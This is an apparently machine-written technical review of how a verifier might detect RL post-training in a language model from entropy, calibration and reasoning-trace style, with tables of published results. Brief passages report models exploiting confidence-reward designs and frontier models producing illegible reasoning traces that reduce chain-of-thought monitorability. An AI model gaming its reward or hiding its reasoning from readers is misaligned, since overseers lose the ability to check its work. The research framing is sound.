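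A hidden temperature setting distorts the entropy measurement more. At temperature $T$, the service raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. The four answers in the earlier example have an entropy of 1.85 bits at a temperature of 1, 1.56 bits at 0.5 and 1.05 bits at 0.25. RL with a penalty strength of 0.2 left almost the same entropy, 1.03 bits. Many services also cut off the least likely tokens. If the service drops the last 10 per cent of probability, the example has an entropy of 1.53 bits without any training.

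The answers that remain can show whether a lower temperature or RL reduced the diversity. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raises the probability of the first answer, which is wrong, from 0.40 to 0.72, whereas RL removes that answer. Temperature never changes the order of the probabilities of single-token answers, such as a number or a letter, so if the model under test ranks them differently from its reference, something other than temperature must be responsible. This check is less reliable for longer answers, because the service applies the temperature at each token and the effects compound.

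The choice of clusters also affects the estimate. If one verifier puts metaphors of rivers and streams in the same cluster and another separates them, they will produce different entropies for the same answers. Counting distinct words is a worse measure, because wording can become more varied while meaning becomes more uniform. After post-training, the Olmo Think model's lexical diversity in story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

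Choosing the reference model is the hardest part. An SFT-only version of the same model would be best, but the verifier usually has at most the base model. The prompt format can also affect the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, itself reduces diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raises diversity, so an operator's hidden instructions could shift the result in either direction.

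### Narrow models without RL, and wide models with it

SFT is the main source of false positives because it can also lower entropy. The Olmo figures are one example, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy generally falls when a developer trains a model to convergence on a fixed set of solutions, because the model learns the peaks of that data's distribution and loses the rest. Entropy collapse on a given problem also doesn't show that the model trained on that problem, since Tao and colleagues saw sparse entropy on unseen problems too.

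False negatives are more worrying because developers have good reasons to prevent entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on one task and then on another. The model whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models that had kept their entropy continued to learn. A developer who plans many rounds of RL therefore benefits from keeping entropy high, even with no intention of misleading a verifier.

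Tools for controlling entropy during training are already common. Cui and colleagues limit the updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage, which reduce entropy fastest. The widely used training library verl documents this method in its *Recipe*, which reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-weight one. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a fixed entropy bonus often doesn't work, but extra reward for rarely seen answers does reduce collapse. In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), sampling the rollouts at a temperature above 1 raises entropy relative to ordinary training, and sampling below 1 lowers it.

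Developers can also repair a collapse after it happens. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in reward as a sign of collapse. The training software then returns to the last checkpoint before the fall and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, so the collapsed weights never reach the finished model.

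On-policy distillation can also lower entropy. *CRISP* (2026) shortened the reasoning of two Qwen3 models by training each on its own outputs, with the model itself as teacher. Average entropy fell from 0.33 to 0.29 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.33 to 0.32 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The measurements cover only 99 training steps, so a longer run might narrow the outputs more.

Even with the parent checkpoint, a verifier who compared average entropy before and after RL would find roughly the same value if training had used the controllers built by Petrenko and colleagues or by Jin, Gao and colleagues. Both controllers target the model's entropy at the start of RL. They keep only the average over training prompts steady, so the distribution might still narrow at some tokens and widen at others, which a token-by-token comparison might detect.

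## Loss of calibration

A fall in entropy is justified if the answers that gain probability are correct more often. Measuring calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, tests for this. In a calibrated model, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, the model is overconfident.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A verifier asks the model $N$ questions with known answers, sorts the responses into bins by confidence, and computes

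$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. With 100 questions and three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
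| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15, so confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average. Underconfidence also raises the ECE, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. In this example 67 answers are right, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.67 would have an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

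### Three kinds of confidence

Token probabilities give a model's confidence directly when the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) asks the model whether its answer is correct and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

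Agreement among repeated samples measures a model's confidence using only its text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

A model's answer probabilities, the agreement among its sampled answers, and the percentage it states can give different estimates of its confidence. RL changes the answer probabilities, and therefore how often samples agree, but a reward for correct answers does not depend on the stated percentage.

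### Why pretraining favours calibration and a correctness reward doesn't

If a model gives probability 0.7 to its preferred answer on many two-way questions, and that answer is right 60 per cent of the time, its average cross-entropy loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696$. Lowering the probability to 0.6 cuts the loss to its minimum, 0.673, so pretraining pushes the model towards a probability that matches its accuracy.

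Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence can reduce the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. Those based on confidence should be among them if the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. SFT minimizes the same loss, so the argument also applies to SFT, but only for questions like those in its training data.

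A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not encourage a model to match its probabilities to the chance that each answer is right. Suppose answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and answer B has 40 per cent. A model that gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent earns $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ on average, but one that always gives A earns 0.6. *SanSi* (2026) concludes that, for a model choosing among fixed options, such a reward trains the choice of answer but not the probability assigned to it. A reward based on human preferences gives credit for expressing doubt only if the people who compared the responses preferred it.

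In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech apply this reasoning to admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" scores zero, as a wrong answer does, then any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t=0.9$, the penalty is 9 points.

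They prove a result about scoring rules and argue that optimizing models for these benchmarks during post-training may encourage confident guessing. They did not train a model with RL to measure the effect, and they acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions.

### From GPT-4 to comparisons stage by stage

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts with the labels "before" and "after" reinforcement learning. However, the original charts compare only the pretrained model and the final post-trained model, so they can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

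*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the effects of SFT and RLHF separately. It found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, damaged calibration significantly, and that three further epochs of RLHF made little difference. Nakkiran and colleagues found a different pattern in a family of models built on Mistral-7B, where the base model and the SFT model were both better calibrated than the model that was also trained with DPO.

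Huang and colleagues followed the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model through all its stages, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95:

| Checkpoint | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8.0% |
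| After DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 11.6% |
| After verifiable-reward RL | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13.5% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, matters most for calibration. In a calibrated model, at most 5 per cent of confident answers should be wrong, and only the base model meets that standard. Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors rose 13.7-fold, but much of that rise came from a fourfold increase in the number of confident answers, while the error rate among them roughly tripled. Verifiable-reward RL added 1.9 percentage points to that error rate, compared with 3.9 for SFT and 3.6 for DPO, though Tülu's RL stage was small.

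Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. It gives the base Mistral model an overall accuracy of 52.3 per cent, but 28.5 and 45.1 per cent on the two question sets that make up the total.

The prompt format also contributes to overconfidence. Huang and colleagues tested post-trained models with their normal chat template and with the bare prompts used for the base models. The base Mistral model made 63 confident errors, while the post-trained model made 1,630 with the template and 864 without it. For Llama 3, the counts were 18, 637 and 108. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights, yet removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral and 85 per cent of it in Llama. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller template effect across six models. Instruction tuning added 13.1 percentage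 points to ECE on average, and the template added another 2.7.

### SFT and RL from the same starting model

Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model for 1,600 steps with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data. The results are averages over seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
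| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT produced much better calibration than GRPO or DPO. But GRPO and DPO also lowered expected calibration error (ECE), even though the paper's abstract describes them as degrading reliability. The starting model's developer had already trained it with GRPO, so the experiment mainly shows that SFT can repair calibration after RL. For some tasks, the training data also included the yes-or-no questions used to measure confidence, which probably helped SFT.

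*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) trained the same base models with SFT and GRPO. GRPO gained more accuracy but remained overconfident, while SFT was much better calibrated even on unfamiliar data. The paper's explanation is that RL had few cautious responses to reinforce, because the probability of the final decision varied little across 64 responses sampled per question from the base models.

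In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362.

Calibration depends on the RL algorithm as well as the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random events, and rewarded each with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

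Suppose an event happens 80 per cent of the time and the model's rollouts state probabilities close to 0.8. Stating a probability 0.01 higher raises the reward by about 0.0125 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.05 if it doesn't. These changes cancel when weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, so 0.8 is stable. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the upward and downward adjustments equal in size. The upward adjustment then dominates because it occurs four times as often, and the stated probability drifts towards 1.

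### Reasoning models can be better calibrated

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families. The reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. At least one of the six, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through SFT, so the better calibration isn't specific to RL.

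*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that on reasoning-heavy tasks, models trained to reason through either SFT or RL were better calibrated than ordinary instruction-tuned models. The results were less consistent on factual questions, where small SFT reasoning models were often worse calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions.

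Reasoning before answering can also worsen calibration, even without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples disagreed with it. Underconfidence and overconfidence both raise ECE, so a verifier needs to check whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

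### Rewards that train for calibration

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the result $c$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RL with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes both an answer and its confidence. The reward is

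$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the model earns an average reward of 0.36 by stating a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 by stating 1. When the model states its actual chance of being right, its expected reward is the square of that chance, so it still gains by choosing the most likely answer.

Several later studies found that rewards of this kind improve calibration. In *SanSi*, RL with a Brier-type reward gave ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 in three runs, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, with about the same accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combined a correctness reward with one based on agreement among samples. On a Llama model, this raised accuracy from 19 to 27 per cent, less than the 31 per cent reached by ordinary verifiable-reward RL, but AUROC was 0.91 instead of 0.81. On a Qwen model, ECE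 ended far below that of both the starting model and the ordinary RL model.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these rewards improved ECE but reduced AUROC, because the models tried too few different confidence values during training. SFT on confidence before RL doubled the number of values they tried and improved both measures. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can exploit some reward designs through the confidence they state.

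A developer can also repair calibration after ordinary RL, as Xie and colleagues did with SFT. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses further fine-tuning for the same purpose. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent with a correction based on a small pretrained model. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence against even heavy RL.

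### Running the test and reading a bad score

A verifier needs questions with known answers, a base model for comparison, and either token probabilities or many samples per question. Both models should receive the same prompts, with and without the chat template. Xie and colleagues needed only the 20 most likely tokens at a single position.

Small tests overstate expected calibration error (ECE). A perfectly calibrated model that answers about 70 per cent of questions correctly will have an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance alone on 1,000 questions sorted into ten equal bins, and about 0.08 on 200 questions. When confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, taking too few samples per question exaggerates it. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more frequent one will make up 64 per cent of 8 samples on average, and 56 per cent of 50.

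Lowering the temperature also makes samples agree more often than the model's probabilities imply. At a temperature of 0.5, a calibrated model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 returns the first 69 per cent of the time, and so looks overconfident.

Calibration can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the training. Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.026 for a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on school mathematics and 0.181 on trivia. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on US medical licensing questions, answers given a probability of about 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 55 per cent for GPT-3.5. A fixed ECE threshold for detecting RL would therefore not transfer between models or tests.

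A worse calibration score than the base model's on the same prompts is reasonable evidence of post-training. It is much weaker evidence of RL, because SFT alone doubled the error rate among Tülu's confident answers. If the verifier also has the SFT checkpoint, a further loss of calibration after SFT suggests preference training or RL, but DPO produced a larger loss than verifiable-reward RL did.

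Calibration is also a poor guide to how much RL the developer used. Once GRPO has pushed average confidence above 0.98, further training can raise it by less than 0.02.

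## The style of reasoning traces

Measuring entropy or calibration takes many answers, but a reader can notice something strange in a single reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. Researchers have associated RL with traces that are very long, include remarks such as "Wait, let me check", switch between languages, use ordinary words in odd senses, or contain passages that people can't follow.

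### Why the trace is free to change

Under verifiable-reward RL, the program usually checks only the final answer. If $z$ is the trace and $a^*$ is the right answer to question $x$, the model's expected reward is

$$R(x)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

The trace affects the reward only by changing the chance of a right answer, so two traces that lead to the right answer equally often get the same average reward, even if one is clear English and the other is gibberish. SFT instead trains the model to predict every token of an example, so drifting from the example's wording raises the loss.

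Reinforcement learning can change the style of reasoning traces in two ways. Habits that make right answers more likely, such as checking a calculation, become more common because they increase reward. Other habits could spread by accident. GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same advantage, so a stray phrase becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered, though over many samples such accidents should mostly cancel. A KL penalty limits both kinds of change, but R1-Zero's penalty was weak and applied only to drift from a recent copy of the model.

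Developers can also reward the trace directly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a last RL stage for R1 in which the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness reward model also scored the trace.

### Length

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although length was not rewarded. Length and accuracy both increased most at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length. Response length therefore depends partly on a limit the developer sets.

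RL can also shorten traces. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which SFT had taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such long solutions that 48 per cent of them reached the 3,072-token limit and received no reward. After 400 steps of GRPO, the average response fell from 2,466 to 767 tokens, and accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

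SFT can teach a model to write long reasoning traces without any RL. DeepSeek prepared supervised data for R1 in which the mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens, and it used the same data to fine-tune smaller models. A verifier who sees 6,000-token traces can infer that the developer trained the model to reason at length, but not how.

### Counting "wait"

DeepSeek asked three experts to list words that signal reflection and merged their answers into one list of ten, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, which DeepSeek describes as an "aha moment" in the model's development. The spike came at about the time DeepSeek raised the limit on output length, and longer outputs alone would raise any count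 that doesn't adjust for length.

*SRPO* (2025) also reports that reflection became more frequent during RL. It counted responses that contained at least one phrase from a list, but the list included "but" and "maybe", which appear in almost any long response.

Such words can indicate RL only if models without RL rarely write them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 competition mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero wrote them more often, though not necessarily with higher accuracy. The words probably came from the pretraining data, which DeepSeek acknowledges contained many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models, as well as a significant volume of reasoning traces.

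Counting words can also miss the behaviour that the words are supposed to indicate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself without writing "Wait, wait", and another in which the model already showed reflection before the first pass over the data.

### Training data supplies the word

Kou and colleagues traced "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to 500 competition mathematics problems from 120 models and checkpoints and counted the word per 1,000 tokens, which removes the effect of length. The table groups the models by training route:

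| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RL on a base model that lacks it, without SFT | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, base model lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Any post-training, base model already uses it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL, starting model already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The 18 RL runs in the top row raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so the models learned a great deal almost without using "wait". In Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model, accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, while "wait" appeared four times in 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from a prompt format that lowered the base model's score, but the rarity of the word doesn't depend on the format.

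The one exception was General-Reasoner, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after RL the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model already had a latent tendency to write "wait" because Qwen3's pretraining data included reasoning-like text.

In the fully documented OLMo-3 model with 7 billion weights, the word's rate rose before RL began, from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining stage to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. The comparisons are observational and show the training stage at which the word became common, but not which examples caused the increase.

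However, the evidence is good enough to reject the simple test of looking for "wait" in a trace. The word's presence is evidence that the model's training data contained reasoning traces, and its absence is not evidence against RL. The choice of word also seems to come from the data. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which also learned from traces, opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and rarely writes "wait".

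### What RL does to an inherited habit

With the parent checkpoint, a verifier could ask whether the rate of "wait" changed. Kou and colleagues' results give no consistent direction:

| Starting model | RL training | Rate after RL divided by rate before |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | developer's recipe | 2.5 |
| MiMo 7B base | developer's recipe | 1.3 |
| MiMo 7B after SFT | developer's recipe | 1.8 |
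| OLMo-3 7B after SFT and DPO | developer's recipe | 1.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B after SFT and DPO | developer's recipe | 0.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | GRPO without a KL penalty, 400 steps | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B after SFT on 512 traces | GRPO, 400 steps | 0 |

In the last row, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens after SFT and never in 3 million tokens after RL. Responses became much shorter in this run, so Kou and colleagues repeated it with a limit of 8,192 tokens to test whether the old limit was responsible, but "wait" still almost disappeared.

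The rate of "wait" is also a poor measure of the amount of RL. In the OLMo-3 run from the base model, it rose from about 5 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900, then fell to about 12 by the end. The rate also depends heavily on sampling temperature. At 0.6 instead of 1.0, the finished model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens and the base model 5.1 times, so any comparison with a reference model is doubtful if a service hides its temperature.

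RL also changed how the OLMo-3 base model used "Wait". The share of occurrences followed by a comma fell from 89 to 38 per cent, as the model more often wrote phrases such as "Wait no", and the sentences the word opened shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. Losing the comma is not a consistent trace of RL, however, because RL after SFT in the same model family raised the share with a comma from 55 to 78 per cent.

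Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" signals an error. They gave each model the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic mistake, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences. If HR is how often it follows a mistake and FA is how often it follows correct steps, signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{HR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FA})$$

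where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. In the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1 per cent of mistakes and 19.9 per cent of correct steps, which gives a $d'$ of 0.77. After RL the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent, and $d'$ was 1.29. The word became a better alarm, although false alarms also became more common. In the models that had SFT and DPO before RL, a similar measure covering all such words changed little. It rose slightly in the 7-billion-weight model and fell slightly in the larger one.

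Using another model to judge the behaviour avoids relying on particular words. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o to label backtracking, verification, subgoals and enumeration of cases in each response. These judgements can mislead. On 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after RL, a panel of people found that the share of genuine revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent, but one of the two judge models that Kou and colleagues tried showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent.

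### Mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. Outcome-only reward does not penalize switching.

To prevent language switching in R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. A trace of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets 0.95, 0.05 less than a trace entirely in the target language. This difference is small next to the reward of 1 for a right answer, but it can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 rollouts in a group are right and only one mixes languages, that one has an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 16 would receive.

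DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Language consistency deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. Since developers can remove language mixing with little loss in performance, a verifier should expect it only from those who didn't mind it or didn't notice it.

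Language mixing has causes other than RL. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese, and attributes this to the languages in the base model's training data. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, doubt that mixing always counts as a departure from human language, because bilingual people also switch languages in conversation.

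### Odd words and illegible passages

Some traces from leading commercial models contain stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of a GPT-5 trace that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its testing. It includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" between ordinary remarks about code. They also point to "Claudish", users' name for the idiosyncratic prose of Anthropic's Claude models. One example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", means that only owners can merge. It comes from a website that translates such prose into plain English, so it illustrates the models' writing style and not necessarily their hidden reasoning.

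In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found unreadable passages within otherwise valid traces. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing these passages considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the model was using them. They cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026) as finding similar text in the internal traces of frontier models.

These observations concern finished models trained with SFT, preference training and RL, so they can't show which stage produced the odd text. Kou and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, which found that hard-to-read terms in the traces of OpenAI's o3 became more frequent during RL.

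Measures of legibility differ in what they count as illegible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces from 0 to 4, and gives 0 both to gibberish and to a trace in a different language from the prompt, such as a clear English trace in response to a Finnish question. *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a trace that is illegible or irrelevant to the task, so it counts an intelligible digression the same way as corrupted text.

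Some incoherence comes from sampling alone. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's second RL stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. A verifier who samples at a high temperature could mistake the resulting incoherence for an effect of RL.

### Unbounded and bounded drift

Sullivan and Koller give a formal version of the argument that RL leaves the trace free. They imagine a fixed distribution $P^{\text{HL}}$ of the traces and answers that people would write for each question. Nobody can compute it, but the proofs need only assume that it exists. Language drift is the model's average divergence from it:

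$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^{\text{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Because the human distribution comes first, drift grows when the model almost never writes what people would write.

The proofs assume that vocabulary and text length are finite, and that the human distribution, the SFT data and the model each give every possible trace and answer a nonzero probability. They also assume that the possible answers to a question are not all equally likely in the RL data. Sullivan and Koller define an RL run as any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. They define an SFT run as any sequence of checkpoints whose cross-entropy on the training data never rises.

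Under these assumptions, drift during verifiable-reward RL has no upper limit. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller construct an extreme model $\pi^*$ that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the most likely right answer. They then mix it with the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\Big)\pi^*$$

As $n$ grows, reward rises towards its maximum while the probability of every ordinary trace approaches zero. If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, drift would be about 6.6 bits at $n=99$ and about 20 bits at $n=999{,}999$, and would keep growing with $n$.

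Under SFT, drift can never exceed some finite value $\gamma$, which depends on the starting model and the data. The training distribution is fixed, so its distance from human language is too. A model whose loss never rises can't move arbitrarily far from that distribution, so it can't move arbitrarily far from human language either.

The contrast is real but of little use for predicting how a trained model will look. The bound for SFT depends on the largest ratio between the probability that people give a text and the probability that the SFT data gives it. If people were twice as likely to write each token of some 100-token trace, that ratio would be at least about $10^{30}$, so the limit on drift could be too high to matter. The proof for RL shows that a run with extreme drift would satisfy the definition, but not that gradient steps from a real model would ever produce one. Sullivan and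 Koller note that an SFT run could drift further than an RL run on the same task.

They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the maximum expected reward. They take this to suggest that developers can't keep traces readable at the frontier without losing performance. But their measure covers answers as well as traces, so a model drifts if it is right more often than people. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and a model does so 99 per cent of the time, with traces that are ordinary for the answers they reach. The model's drift is 1.7 bits, and at 99.9 per cent accuracy it is 3.0 bits. Sullivan and Koller concede that the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that on questions people usually get wrong, a model must either reason differently or attach right answers to wrong reasoning, which changes what the reasoning means.

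### Drift in three small models

Sullivan and Koller expect RL as developers run it to cause drift only when the task is new to the model. If the base model can already solve the task, RL only has to make the existing behaviour more frequent, which they call behaviour sharpening. If the model can't, RL has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing.

They tested this on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, using GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with written solutions. They trained each model with SFT on those solutions and, separately, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They chose the best settings for each method and then ran five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

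The base models tended to answer the question and then invent further questions until they reached the length limit, but were graded on their last answer. A model whose first answer was often right therefore only needed to learn when to stop. This was largely true of Qwen, whose first or last answer was right 61 per cent of the time before training. The figure was 8 per cent for Llama and 3 per cent for Gemma, so both had to learn something new.

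To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at every 10 per cent of its length, from 0 to 90 per cent. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the final answer from the partial trace, without the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The legibility column in the table gives the area under the curve of RL's score minus SFT's, so a negative value means the RL traces were harder to follow. For the last column, the other four runs of the same model and method made the guesses.

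| Model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility, RL minus SFT | Legibility to sibling runs, RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The accuracy gaps could have affected legibility, so the study also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. The legibility differences between these were −0.28, −0.18 and +0.01. Replacing each trace with one written for another question lowered the probability of the original answer in every model, so the answers depended on the content of the traces.

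Qwen gained the most accuracy from RL, with no measurable loss of legibility. A model already taught to reason by SFT may likewise need mostly sharpening, so its traces could look ordinary even after a long RL stage.

In the last column, Llama and Gemma models from RL runs that differed only in their random seed were worse at following one another's traces than models from SFT runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RL run drifted in its own direction. If so, a verifier can't collect traces from known RL models, learn their common style and look for it in a new model, because there may be no common style.

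The measured differences are small. The paper predicts almost no gap until a reader has seen about half the trace, so the area could hardly reach 0.56 on an axis from 0 to 1. The paper probably counts each tenth of the trace as one unit, which would make the average gap for Llama only two or three percentage points. The sample traces are also readable. In one, an RL-trained Llama model correctly calculates that grooming a dog costs $70 after a discount, but it begins with "The total cost of the dog is $100", confusing the price of the grooming with the price of the dog.

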